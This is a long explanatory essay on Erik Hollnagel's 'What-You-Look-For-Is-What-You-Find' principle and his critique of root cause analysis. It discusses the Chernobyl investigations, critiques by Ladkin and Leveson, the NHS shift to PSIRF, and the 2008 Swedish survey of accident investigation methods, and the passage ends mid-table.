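# Erik Hollnagel's "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" principle and his critique of accident investigation

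## What Hollnagel's principle says

What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find, or WYLFIWYF, is the principle in safety science that the assumptions accident investigators start from largely determine what they find. Erik Hollnagel, who named it, has worked since 1971 in universities, research centres and industry on problems ranging from nuclear power to air traffic management and health care, according to the author biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. He helped found resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how everyday work goes well. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), an interview he gave as a professor of patient safety at Jönköping University in Sweden, he said its basic idea is that things happen in much the same way whether they end well or badly, so anyone who wants to understand failure should first understand ordinary success.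 Lund University (2026) listed him as a keynote speaker for June 2026.

Most investigators set out to find what broke. WYLFIWYF is Hollnagel's account of why they so reliably succeed.

### Investigations, analyses, models and methods

The principle rests on two distinctions that people in the field often blur. The first is between accident investigation and accident analysis. In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) use "accident investigation" for the whole process: planning, finding people and time, collecting and analysing data, making recommendations, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Accident analysis is the step of working out what happened from the available data. Most of the methods they surveyed were analysis methods and offered little help with the other steps.

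The other distinction is between a model and a method. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. An investigation method is a procedure, usually step by step, for explaining one particular accident. The method is meant to make investigators apply the model's concepts consistently, so that the result depends less on who investigates. This consistency is valuable, but applying the method also brings the model's assumptions into every case.

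Accident models fall into three families. Imagine a maintenance worker who opens the wrong valve and is badly scalded.

In a simple linear model, an accident is the end of a single chain of causes and effects. For example, a worker misread a label, so he opened the wrong valve, and steam hit him. The classic version is the domino model that Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, published in 1931.

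A complex linear model also includes hidden weaknesses that existed before the accident. The best known is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each of an organisation's defences is a slice with holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. In this model, the misread label led to the accident only because two labels looked alike, the shift was short-staffed and nobody had fitted a lock to the valve.

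In a systemic model, an accident can happen without anything failing. The crew always identified the valve by its position instead of its label, because that was quicker and it worked. On this day another crew had switched the pipes over early, also for good reasons. Together, these two normal ways of working caused the accident. Hollnagel designed his own method, FRAM, to look for such combinations.

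### The principle step by step

Hollnagel's fullest one-sentence statement of the principle, in his book *The ETTO Principle* (2009), is that "assumptions about what we are going to see" will "to a large extent" determine what we find. He called this a simple recognition of a fact and applied it to most human endeavours, including accident investigation. The software engineer John Allspaw reproduces the statement in *Myth* (2015), a short note on looking back at incidents.

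The 2008 survey illustrates this with two methods. Someone doing a root cause analysis, which traces an accident to causes whose correction should prevent a repeat, will tend to look for definitive causes and will probably find some. Someone doing a Swiss cheese analysis will tend to look for latent conditions, the hidden weaknesses of the second family, and will probably find some of those.

The model influences the investigation in four steps. First, it supplies categories, such as errors, barriers, latent conditions or variations in normal work. Second, these categories guide whom the investigator interviews and which records they pull. Hollnagel and Speziali add that this effect is stronger where an organisation uses the same method regularly, presumably because people there learn what the form requires. Third, the data limit the explanation, because it can only draw on facts that someone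 gathered. If no one asked the scalded man's colleagues how they normally pick a valve, their normal practice will not appear in the report. Fourth, the explanation limits the recommendations. An investigator using a simple linear model will want a clearer label or more training, while one using the Swiss cheese model will want a lock and more staff on the shift. Only someone who had learned about the early switch-over would think of changing how the two crews talk to each other.

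Accident Evolution and Barrier Analysis (AEB), one of the surveyed methods, illustrates the principle. The analyst starts with a flow chart of empty boxes in two columns, one for human systems and one for technical systems, and fills them with failures, malfunctions and errors in chronological order. The analyst then looks between each pair of boxes for a barrier that could have stopped the sequence but did not. The chart has no place for anything that went normally. Hollnagel and Speziali conclude that, in practice, AEB can lead only to recommendations about strengthening barriers. They make a similar point about HERA, a method from European air traffic management, whose users look for human error first and for the conditions people were working in afterwards.

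In real organisations, the model does not always come before the method. Ludwig Benner, who compared the models and methods of US government agencies in 1985, expected to find a model behind every method. He sometimes did, but in other cases the method had come first and shaped the model, or an agency's traditional way of analysing accidents had determined both. This hardly weakens Hollnagel's point, because an investigator can inherit assumptions from a form even if nobody chose them.

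### How an investigation could impede learning

Hollnagel set out the principle in a book chapter, *Investigations as an impediment to learning* (2008), whose title also appears with "Investigation" in the singular. The survey, from the same year, credits the chapter with both WYLFIWYF and the claim that the analysis indirectly determines what data people collect and to some extent constrains what they recommend.

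The survey's remarks on learning suggest how to read the title, which sounds perverse because learning is the usual reason for investigating anything. According to the survey, some organisations seem to think they have learned from experience once they have filled a database, because they confuse data with experience. An investigation can give the same false comfort. Everyone feels that the matter is closed once there is a cause and a list of actions, but the finding mostly repeats the assumptions the investigators started with. The damage should be worst with new kinds of accident. Hollnagel and Speziali estimate that methods typically lag two decades or more behind the systems they are meant for, so investigators are likely to explain a new kind of accident in familiar terms.

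None of this is a case for giving up on investigations. Hollnagel has since called them worthwhile, so long as people recognise their limits.

### Two readings, and a neighbouring idea

"To a large extent" is open to weaker and stronger readings. On a weak reading, methods make some findings more likely than others, so two teams using different methods would produce overlapping reports with different emphases. On a strong reading, methods determine the findings, so investigators could write them from the manual without visiting the site.

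Hollnagel's wording moves between the weak and strong readings. Investigators "tend to" look for certain things, which is weak, but AEB "can only" lead to one sort of recommendation, which is strong, at least about recommendations. He should be held to the weak reading, because the strong one undermines his own survey with Speziali. They write that new methods were developed because accidents kept happening that the existing methods could not explain. If methods fully determined what investigators found, nobody using them would have noticed this. Hollnagel and Speziali also say that no one can begin an investigation with a completely open mind, yet they want investigators to assess an accident informally before choosing a method. They think an experienced investigator should be able to do this without bias from premature assumptions about the cause, which is hard to reconcile with even the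 weak reading and impossible under the strong one.

The weak reading differs from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and disregard the rest. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, use Hollnagel's phrase for the effect of prior assumptions and models on findings, and describe confirmation bias as a habit of human reasoning. A sceptical colleague might catch an investigator who is biased towards a favourite theory. But a scrupulous investigator with no theory who uses the AEB chart will still describe the accident as a set of errors, and a second would describe it in much the same way. The two effects also reinforce each other. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that expectations are partly embedded in an organisation's routines and norms, and lead people towards evidence that confirms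 them.

### The wider version of 2019

Hollnagel later broadened the principle in a 2019 article with Fiona Macleod, who writes on safety in the chemical industry. A shorter version appeared in The Chemical Engineer as *The Imperfections of Accident Analysis*. Hollnagel and Macleod still put assumptions about possible causes first, and say these are often built into the method and go unnoticed. But they also list other constraints, such as deadlines and limited resources, which restrict how deeply investigators can look, and pressure for answers from the public and politicians. Investigators are also often really looking for people or organisations to blame, whom they then accept as causes.

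Extending the principle to influences such as deadlines and pressure to find a culprit makes it more realistic but less precise. A deadline is not an assumption about accidents, and it may decide when the analysis ends (the "stop rule") without favouring any particular kind of cause. Pressure to find a culprit does favour a particular kind of cause, but it comes from outside the method, so a better method would not remove it. If the principle covers all of these influences, almost any defect in an investigation counts as an instance of it, and it becomes harder to say what would count as evidence against it.

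### Chernobyl, investigated twice

Hollnagel and Speziali note that the same accident is very rarely investigated in more than one way. The 2019 article gives an example that comes close. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported twice on the explosion that destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

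The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of whether a turbine could supply electricity for the short time before the emergency diesel generators took over. Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna in late August, and INSAG wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) in the following week. INSAG stated that the operators had deliberately broken rules, withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. The revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), shifted the emphasis to the design of the reactor, the rods and the control room. Hollnagel and Macleod see this as an example of WYLFIWYF, because the first investigators blamed the shift crew and the design received attention only later.

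The contrast is weaker in the documents themselves. The IAEA's 1986 report already described the reactor's dangerous positive power coefficient, which meant that at low power any rise in output tended to cause a further rise. The Soviet side had been fairly open about the design flaws too, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported just before the Vienna meeting. The same article quotes an IAEA analyst calling the accident human error. Most of the blame still fell on the staff, as Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* observed in December 1986. In 1992 INSAG did not retract its first report, and it still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged".

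How much of the shift came from new information? A lot. The most important item was the rods. Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction, but these had graphite sections attached below the absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel and for a moment increased the reaction there. Pressing the emergency shutdown could therefore make things worse, and INSAG came to think it probably had been decisive. Soviet engineers had known of the effect since 1983, from another plant, but did not mention it in Vienna. Several of the alleged violations also fell away:

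| What INSAG said in 1986 | What it said in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of heat | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Blocking the emergency cooling system broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it, and had |
| The operators should not have blocked the shutdown signal from the turbines | Normal procedures at low power required them to block it |
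| The operators kept too few rods in the core | They did, but they probably did not know the figure at the time, or why it mattered so much |

In an article in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov questions how much closer to the truth the revision came and rejects a common account of how the cooling water behaved. He had an obvious stake in the answer, since he was the engineer who oversaw the test and later went to prison for it.

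INSAG's assumptions changed as well. It admitted that in 1986 it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios", although it knew there were others. The IAEA's 1992 revision covers regulators and designers, whom the first report had barely discussed, and gives more prominence to design problems that INSAG had already partly recognised. INSAG even asked whether it matters which weakness set off the explosion if any of several could have, a question that reflects a different idea of what an investigation is for. The most suggestive case is "safety culture", a term INSAG coined in its first Chernobyl report. In 1991 it published a document on the subject, tracing such a culture back to national law and regulation. A year later it found a lack of safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, from design to regulation. It may well have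 been right, but it was applying a category it had only recently created.

Most of the change in blame nonetheless seems to have come from new information. INSAG wrote that its first account would certainly have been different had it known about the rods, and that change would have required no new method or outlook. If the 1986 group had had the outlook of 1992 but only the facts of 1986, it could have given more weight to the power coefficient and the poor instruments, but it would still have accused the operators of breaking a 700-megawatt rule that did not exist. Part of the trouble was that one party held the evidence and INSAG had only a week, which fits the wider 2019 version of the principle better than the original.

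But the information emerged partly because people looked for it. In late 1986, some analysts' calculations did not reproduce the power surge that the Soviet scientists had published, so the analysts looked for an additional mechanism. The rod effect apparently first came up in public in Western work of this kind. INSAG had an explanation it found plausible and did not look further, as the weak reading would predict. The strong reading has more difficulty explaining why the analysts, who started from the same Soviet data, abandoned the Soviet explanation when it did not fit their calculations.

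## Why Hollnagel rejects the search for a root cause

Hollnagel thinks investigators generally stop when they find an explanation that is good enough, as INSAG did in 1986. In *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, the opening chapter of *The ETTO Principle* (2009), he concludes that the "real or true cause" of an accident is a meaningless concept. He mainly criticizes root cause analysis (RCA).

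### How root cause analysis works

Hollnagel and Speziali break RCA into six steps. Applied to the maintenance worker who opened the wrong valve, they might go like this:

1. Determine the sequence of events. The worker went to the valves and opened the wrong one, and steam hit him.
2. Define the causal factors. He misread a label.
3. Analyse the root causes of each factor. Two labels looked alike.
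4. Analyse the generic causes of each root cause. The plant has no standard for labels.
5. Develop and evaluate corrective actions. The plant could replace the labels and write a standard.
6. Report the actions and carry them out.

Root cause analysis (RCA) includes a step for looking beneath the root cause, although its name implies that the search ends there. Hollnagel and Speziali grant that RCA is efficient and fairly robust, since the analyst simply works backwards from effect to cause, but they object that this simplicity confines the search to the method's own categories.

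Hollnagel quotes two definitions of a root cause. In the 2008 survey, it is the factor or factors that, "if corrected, would prevent recurrence of the accident". In the 2009 book, it is the most basic cause that investigators can reasonably identify, that "management is able to fix", and that, once fixed, will not lead to the problem again or will make it significantly less likely. The second definition adds the condition about management and doesn't require the fix to prevent recurrence entirely.

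The survey also criticizes RCA for a "single cause philosophy", the belief that every outcome has one cause whose removal would prevent it. This is unfair to RCA as the survey describes it, because both definitions allow for several causes and the procedure involves identifying the root causes of every factor. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, describe RCA as a range of approaches and tools, so the criticism may apply only to some versions.

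### From stop rules to constructed causes

Hollnagel starts from the fact that an analyst can always ask "why?" once more. Every analysis therefore needs a stop rule, a criterion for ending it. Most investigators leave theirs vague or never state it.

He then looks at the rules people actually follow. They may stop when:

- they reach the bottom of the method's list of categories;
- the explanation brings psychological relief;
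- they arrive at a cause that people generally accept, such as "human error";
- the explanation suits a government or an institution;
- time, staff or money run out;
- the explanation fits their moral or political values and an alternative would not;
- going further would take them into unfamiliar and perhaps uncomfortable territory.

None of these shows that an explanation is complete, or even correct.

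Hollnagel adds that people prefer causes that fit current norms for explanations, belong clearly to a known part or activity of the system, and can be remedied at an acceptable cost. Lookalike labels meet these criteria well. A failure by two crews to tell each other that they have rearranged their work meets them less well, because it is hard to tie to any one part of the plant and so hard to know what to fix.

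Hollnagel bases the rule about relief on what Nietzsche called "the error of imaginary cause" in *Twilight of the Idols*. Nietzsche argued that the unknown frightens us, so we seize the first interpretation that puts it in familiar terms and take our pleasure in it as a sign that it is true. Hollnagel illustrates this with the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, which sent more than 5,500 people to hospital. Some people with mild poisoning had blamed their symptoms on a cold or their hay-fever medicine.

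Hollnagel concludes that investigators construct causes instead of finding them, and that investigation is a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one. He takes as evidence the requirement that a root cause be something management can fix, because the root cause then depends on who the management is. A shift supervisor can change a label, while a board can also pay for more staff, so the same accident could have one root cause for the supervisor and another for the board.

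Hollnagel's argument shows that investigators choose where to stop tracing causes, but not that they choose which events led to which. Under his own definition, a cause is a "limited set of factors or conditions", identified afterwards, that were necessary and sufficient for the effect. Investigators decide how to limit the set, but they don't decide whether its members were necessary and sufficient.

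Hollnagel may have reached the stronger conclusion by extending an older one. The 2008 survey quotes a 1994 book by David Woods and colleagues, who called the attribution of *error* a social and psychological process. That is plausible, because calling an action an error means comparing it with a standard someone has set. But he uses nearly the same words about causes in general, where the claim is much less obvious.

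### Investigators make trade-offs too

Hollnagel presents the stop rule as a first example of the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO), his principle that nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time. A thorough investigator continues past the first cause until more work would improve the result only marginally, while an efficient one stops at a good enough explanation or uses whatever is available when time runs out.

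Investigators are mostly under pressure to be efficient. Agencies have few investigators, and accidents keep happening. A long inquiry can look like weak leadership, and a simple explanation is easier to act on. Soon after the American blackout of 14 August 2003, it was clear that establishing the cause might take months, and one commentator worried that Congress would try to fix the grid before anyone knew why it had failed.

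The worker who picks a valve by its position trades thoroughness for efficiency, and so does the investigator who settles for the label. This should embarrass an investigator who criticises the worker for taking a shortcut. But Hollnagel does not treat efficiency as a vice. If thoroughness dominates, the response comes too late, and another accident may happen before anyone has understood the last one. ETTO is therefore no reason to condemn investigators merely for stopping early, but it is a reason for them to state why they stopped and what they left unexamined.

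### Other routes to the same accident

In their 2008 survey, Hollnagel and Speziali also object to RCA on logical grounds. They argue that removing a root cause does not guarantee that the effect will not happen, because the same effect may come about in several other ways.

This objection concerns only one of two claims that are easy to run together:

- Without this cause, this accident would not have happened.
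- Without this cause, no such accident will happen again.

Suppose that steam can scald someone at a plant in three independent ways. In any year there is a 1% chance that a misread label leads to a scald, a 1% chance that an early switch-over does, and a 0.5% chance that a leaking seal does. The chance of at least one scald is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995), or about 2.5%. One year a worker misreads a label and is scalded, and the plant eliminates this risk by replacing its labels. The yearly chance of a scald is now 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 1.5%.

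It is true that the worker would have been unhurt that day if he had read the label correctly, but the claim about the future is false because three fifths of the risk remains. The objection therefore defeats the survey's definition, under which correcting a root cause "would prevent recurrence". It does not defeat the book's definition, which requires only a significant reduction, since a cut of two fifths is surely significant.

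The practical importance of the objection depends on how likely each route is, which investigators seldom know. If the other two routes had been a hundred times less likely, new labels would have removed most of the risk of a repeat. A single accident shows that one route exists but reveals very little about the others. The example also assumes that fixing one route leaves the others unchanged, but a new lock might slow the crew down and encourage shortcuts elsewhere. The main danger is that managers who think they have prevented a repeat will have no reason to look for the switch-over or the seal.

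### Ladkin's tests

Peter Ladkin's *Root Cause Analysis* (2012) offers investigators a way to tell a real causal link from a convenient story. Ladkin did not write it as a reply to Hollnagel; it grew out of an attempt to write an international standard. His preferred method, Why-Because Analysis, uses two tests.

The Counterfactual Test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who took the idea from David Hume. Event A is a necessary causal factor of event B if B would not have happened in a world without A that was otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. The Causal Completeness Test checks whether the analyst has listed enough factors. The list passes if, had B not happened, at least one of the listed factors would have been missing too. If the list fails, the analyst must add to it.

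In the version of the scalding in which nothing failed, the worker's action of opening the valve passes the Counterfactual Test but fails the Causal Completeness Test on its own, because he had opened the valve in that position many times without harm. The analyst therefore has to keep looking, and should eventually find the other crew's early switch-over. A strict test can thus lead investigators to something they were not looking for, which is a serious reply to WYLFIWYF.

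Ladkin nevertheless concedes that root causes depend on the stopping rule. He defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no further cause behind it under that rule, which he wants to be reasoned and explicit. He calls the results "demonstrably objective (relative to the stopping rule)". He also accepts that what counts as an immediate cause unavoidably depends on which events the analysts thought significant. An analyst could use the tests to reach the switch-over and still have to decide whether to ask why the crews did not talk to each other.

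Like Hollnagel, Ladkin dislikes definitions of a cause that depend on what can be fixed. If a driver takes a bend too fast and crashes, nobody can "remove" that cause, because it has already happened. Hollnagel infers that causes are relative, whereas Ladkin separates explaining an accident from deciding what to change, which seems the better response. Ladkin's approach does not lead back to a single cause either, as his diagrams of airline accidents typically contain between 30 and 120 items.

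### Leveson and Stoop on learning from failure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is much more hostile. In *Safety III* (2020), she attacks two later books by Hollnagel, from 2014 and 2018, but much of her criticism applies to the earlier argument.

She follows John Stuart Mill in defining a cause as the whole set of conditions that together are enough to produce an effect. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and the cause is all three. Different sets may each be enough for the same event, and engineers routinely draw them as alternative branches of a fault tree. On this view, causal analysis normally includes other routes to an accident, so their existence is no objection to it.

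Leveson also warns against defining "cause" too strictly. Smoking does not always lead to lung cancer, and the Tobacco Institute used this fact for decades to deny that smoking causes it. Hollnagel and Speziali's objection calls for the same caution, because removing one cause can be worthwhile even when others remain. Giving up smoking is worthwhile even though people who have never smoked also get lung cancer.

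In his 2014 book, Hollnagel wrote that in a growing number of cases we can no longer take for granted that we will find the cause. Leveson asks for examples and says she cannot think of any, although she mentions the missing Malaysia Airlines flight 370 elsewhere in the same paper. Her stronger point is that good investigations almost always find many contributors, from physical faults to government policy. Although she accuses Hollnagel throughout of attacking a straw man, she largely agrees with him about root causes. She concedes that he correctly describes how accidents are commonly explained, and her own summary of that practice includes a search for "the root cause". Under the approach she recommends, there is no such thing.

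Hollnagel and Leveson disagree about which events to learn from. Leveson holds that engineers learn almost everything from failure, because accidents expose false assumptions that go unnoticed when things go well. Her example is a husband who always fills the car's tank before coming home. His wife learns not to check the gauge, and one day she is stranded. Leveson sees no point in an investigator studying why brakes usually work, since engineers designed them to work.

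This argument is convincing for brakes but less so for people, because nobody designed the habit of choosing a valve by its position. An investigator who has never asked about that habit does not yet know why the job usually goes well, and so cannot tell what was different on the day of the accident.

In *No Facts, No Glory*, a chapter in a collection on resilience engineering, John Stoop points to a risk in treating investigation as a social process. He argues that without on-site observations, learning has no evidence behind it and consensus becomes "a mere negotiation result". INSAG's first report on Chernobyl is close to what he fears, because one party had supplied most of the facts.

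### Can one constructed cause be better than another?

If Hollnagel meant that all explanations are equally good, his own example would contradict him. The Tokyo passengers who blamed hay-fever medicine had actually inhaled sarin, so their explanation was familiar and comforting but wrong. He also wants investigators to construct "useful and effective explanations", and an explanation is rarely useful for prevention unless it is at least roughly true. For example, new labels will prevent scalds only if people were misreading the old ones.

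The sensible reading of Hollnagel's claim is that investigators construct the selection of causes, and that no single selection is *the* real cause. Investigators choose how far back to go, which factors to stress and what to call them, but not whether the steam would have reached the man if the pipes had stayed as they were. Two reports can therefore differ and both be sound, while a third is mistaken. This claim is reasonable, and much less radical than calling investigation a social process "rather than an objective, technical one".

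It can still be difficult to tell sound explanations from mistaken ones. Hollnagel and Speziali say that even when people investigate an accident in more than one way, there are no obvious independent criteria for rating the findings. This is too pessimistic about the individual links in an explanation, which investigators can often check by experiment or calculation, as analysts did with the Soviet account of the Chernobyl power surge. It is fairer about whole explanations, where the question is what the investigators left out.

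### The NHS moves away from root cause analysis

The National Health Service (NHS) in England is a large organisation that gave up RCA. From 2010, under its Serious Incident Framework, hospitals and other providers investigated serious incidents, typically by RCA, and were supposed to report root causes. They had 60 working days for most investigations. NHS England phased the framework out in 2023.

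For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts about how investigations had worked. They found that meeting deadlines had become the main focus. Managers counted how many investigations were open, closed or overdue, and one member of a patient safety team recalled that an item "needs to be green as opposed to anything else", where green meant complete. This closely matches Hollnagel's stop rule that an investigation ends when time runs out. But national policy set the deadlines, not RCA, so a better method would have faced them too.

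The replacement is the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF). NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022, revised September 2025) accepts that root cause analysis (RCA) was meant to examine whole systems, but says that in practice it "prompts simple linear cause-and-effect analysis" and has consistently failed to bring the benefits needed. Staff should now explore several interacting factors instead of looking for a root cause, and should find out how people do the work on ordinary days. There is no longer a general rule that serious harm requires a full investigation, and staff can choose quicker responses, such as a structured team discussion.

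Much of this matches what Hollnagel recommends. But although NHS England has given up the idea of a single root cause, it still looks for causes, which it calls "contributory factors". Ladkin saw a problem with this in a method from the nuclear industry, whose developers had also replaced causes with contributing factors. They left what counts as a contributing factor implicit in the answers to a checklist. Investigators still need a way to decide whether a factor made a difference.

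Practice has changed less than policy. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) drew on interviews with its own investigators and teachers for its 2025 progress review, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. They reported that NHS staff liked the new approach, especially the move away from blame, but that most had little training in it. By July 2025, 21,952 people had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed it.

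PSIRF's main analytical framework divides a work system into six elements, such as tasks, tools and organisation, and is meant to direct attention to how they interact. HSSIB's interviewees said that beginners tend to sort their findings into separate "buckets" instead. Hollnagel would recognise this as well, because if an analyst stops once every bucket has something in it, the list of categories determines where the analysis ends.

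*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven RCA reports with seven PSIRF reports from one mental health trust. Average quality, scored from 0 to 2, rose from 1.09 for the RCA reports to 1.73 for the PSIRF reports, with clear gains in involving patients and families and in taking a systems approach. But the scoring tool was made for systems-based investigations, so the RCA reports lost some marks for being a different kind of investigation. The tool also gives marks for avoiding counterfactual reasoning, which Ladkin's first test depends on. This criterion is presumably aimed at remarks about what staff should have done, but calling anything a contributory factor already implies that things might have gone differently without it.

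Challinor and colleagues classed 82% of the recommendations in the RCA reports, and 89% of those in the PSIRF reports, as administrative controls, such as training and policy updates, which they rank as the least effective kind. The rise means little because there were so few reports, and the PSIRF ones were all about homicides or other non-accidental deaths while the RCA ones covered a wider mix. But it is discouraging that the trust still recommended mostly the same kinds of remedy after changing its method of investigation.

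## The 2008 survey and the choice of an investigation method

An organisation that gives up root cause analysis still needs another way to investigate accidents. Hollnagel and Speziali's 2008 survey proposed choosing a method to suit the accident instead of using the same method for every accident. If the What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find principle is right, the method partly determines what investigators learn.

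### What the regulator asked for

The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) commissioned the survey. Swedish nuclear plants had used the same investigation method, MTO, since the 1990s. Its name comes from the Swedish for "human, technology, organisation", and it gives equal weight to all three. SKI wanted to know how well MTO could find root causes and prevent repeats, compared with other methods. It put this question to Hollnagel even though he was critical of the idea of root causes.

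Hollnagel and Speziali aimed to cover the main methods developed since the early or mid-1990s, though several on their list are older. They excluded methods meant for risk assessment, technical malfunctions, human reliability or safety management, as well as four that an earlier SKI survey had covered. This left 21 methods, of which they dropped 11 because these overlapped with others or were not primarily for investigating accidents. The 11 included HFACS, which classifies human failures along the lines of the Swiss cheese model, and HPES, the American method on which MTO is based.

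Taking 11 from 21 leaves ten methods, but the survey's summary gives seven and the text describes nine. "Seven" is probably a slip, since the group sizes in the summary add up to nine. The tenth method is barrier analysis, which appears only as a relative of AEB, the method with the chart of errors. A more serious gap is that the 21 methods do not include Accimap, a systemic method from 1997. Hollnagel and Speziali mention it only in passing, as a distant relative of STAMP.

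### From complexity to tractability

To compare the methods, Hollnagel and Speziali borrowed a diagram from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies had become so complex that accidents in them were inevitable. He described systems along two dimensions:

- **Interactions** run from linear to complex. In a complex system, operators rely on indirect information, failed parts are hard to isolate, and there may be feedback loops that nobody intended.
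- **Coupling** runs from loose to tight. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow a fixed order and cannot wait, there is little slack, and trouble in one part spreads quickly to others.

Perrow's main example of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled was the nuclear power plant.

Hollnagel and Speziali kept coupling but replaced complexity with tractability, which is how easy a system is to describe, because "complexity" can refer either to the system itself or to the amount of information needed to describe it. They thought the first sense had no scientifically discoverable meaning, because nobody can talk about a system's complexity apart from some way of viewing it. A system is tractable if people know how it works, if a description needs few details and, most importantly, if the system does not change before the description is finished. A post office on a normal day is tractable,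 but a hospital emergency department and a nuclear plant during an outage are not.

The two dimensions give four groups:

| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Swiss cheese, MTO, CREAM | STAMP, FRAM |
| **Loosely coupled** | AEB, HERA, RCA, HINT/J-HPES | None |

HINT/J-HPES is a Japanese method that applies root cause analysis to minor human errors to spot trends before a serious accident happens. CREAM, which Hollnagel published in 1998, is used to identify the working conditions in which people lose control of a situation. Hollnagel and Speziali call CREAM a borderline case because it could in principle be used for intractable systems too.

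They explain the pattern historically. A new method is usually just about adequate for the accidents of its time, and industry in the 1930s was loosely coupled and tractable. Automation and closer links between systems later made new methods necessary. Loosely coupled, intractable systems are mostly social, such as universities. These systems have had few notable accidents, so nobody developed a method for them.

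Hollnagel and Speziali classed a whole nuclear plant as tightly coupled and more or less intractable, but said an accident in one component might need only a simpler method. SKI concluded in its foreword that methods like MTO suited most nuclear incidents and might even be too powerful for minor ones. The survey therefore gave the regulator little reason to change its usual practice.

### How STAMP and FRAM work

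STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model, treats safety as a matter of control, in which people, organisations and equipment are supposed to enforce certain constraints. The analyst identifies which constraints were violated, who or what should have enforced them, what instructions and feedback passed between the parties, and why this was not enough.

In the case of the maintenance worker who was scalded after another crew had switched the pipes over early, one constraint is that nobody may open a valve that would release steam onto a worker. The worker's supervisor enforces this constraint by assigning jobs, but can enforce it only if the other crew reports what it has changed. A STAMP analysis would direct investigators' attention to this missing feedback. Hollnagel and Speziali thought STAMP prompted revealing questions, but found it laborious and, at the time, suitable only for experienced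 users.

FRAM stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model in 2008 and now stands for Functional Resonance Analysis Method. "Resonance" is a metaphor from physics for how several small variations, each harmless alone, can coincide and produce a large effect. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) lists FRAM's four principles: failures and successes come about in the same way, people constantly make approximate adjustments, some outcomes emerge from the whole rather than any one part, and resonance supplements ordinary cause and effect.

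The survey gives five steps, which might go like this for the scalding:

1. Define the purpose and describe the situation. The analyst wants to understand how the plant changes over its pipes and valves.
2. Identify the essential functions and describe each by its input, output, timing, control, preconditions and resources. Two functions are "switch the pipes over" and "choose the valve". A precondition for choosing correctly by position is that the pipes are where the worker expects.
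3. Describe how each function can vary, both normally and at worst. Crews sometimes switch over early, and workers usually go by position instead of by label.
4. Look for dependencies through which the variations could combine. An early switch-over makes choosing by position dangerous.
5. Find ways to dampen the variation, and decide what to monitor. The crews could announce each switch-over, and the plant could track how often these happen early.

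In RCA, the analyst works backwards from the injury to find a factor to correct, such as the label, so the analysis tends to lead to a repair. In FRAM, the analyst starts from a description of the work, examines how its parts depend on each other, and looks for a combination of factors, none of which has to be a mistake. FRAM therefore tends to lead to better coordination or monitoring.

Hollnagel and Speziali explain where they place RCA and FRAM by what each method assumes. An investigator using RCA can trace causes backwards only if the system is tractable, and can be confident that removing a root cause will prevent a repeat only if the system is loosely coupled. They say FRAM copes better with intractable systems because it describes functions, which may come and go, rather than fixed structures. This argument is rather thin, since the analyst still has to list the functions and describe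 six aspects of each. Hollnagel and Speziali deny that FRAM is better than RCA overall, saying that each suits some problems and neither suits others.

### Six questions and two Swedish incidents

To help investigators choose a method, the survey offers six questions about the accident. The table below applies them, only as an illustration, to two incidents in SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007). The illustration is not Hollnagel and Speziali's.

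The simpler incident happened on 7 November 2006 during a routine test of a gas turbine at the Oskarshamn 2 reactor. A faulty temperature sensor prevented the turbine from starting, and the plant sent the sensor to its manufacturer for a root cause analysis.

The other happened at the Forsmark 1 reactor on 25 July 2006. KSU (2007), a training centre owned by the Swedish nuclear operators, describes it in detail. A mistake during work in a switchyard outside the plant led to a short circuit at 13.20. The generators disconnected from the grid, and a surge of voltage passed through the plant's internal network.

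Forsmark 1 had four parallel emergency power systems and needed two of them. Each included a battery-backed supply and a diesel generator. The surge knocked out two of the battery-backed supplies. All four diesel generators started, but two could not connect because they needed power from the supplies that had just failed. The operators lost some of their screens and had no indication that half of the control rods had gone in. They worked out from the neutron readings that the reactor had shut down. The reactor had enough cooling throughout. The operators restored the missing power by hand after 22 minutes, and after 45 minutes they confirmed that the reactor was stable.

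| Question | Oskarshamn 2 | Forsmark 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was it similar to an earlier event? | Presumably, since sensors often fail | No, the plant's safety analysis had not foreseen it |
| 2. Were procedures ready? | Presumably | Yes, and the crew had practised them |
| 3. Did people control it quickly? | Yes | Disputed |
| 4. Did it stay within one subsystem? | Yes | No, it affected several electrical systems and the control room |
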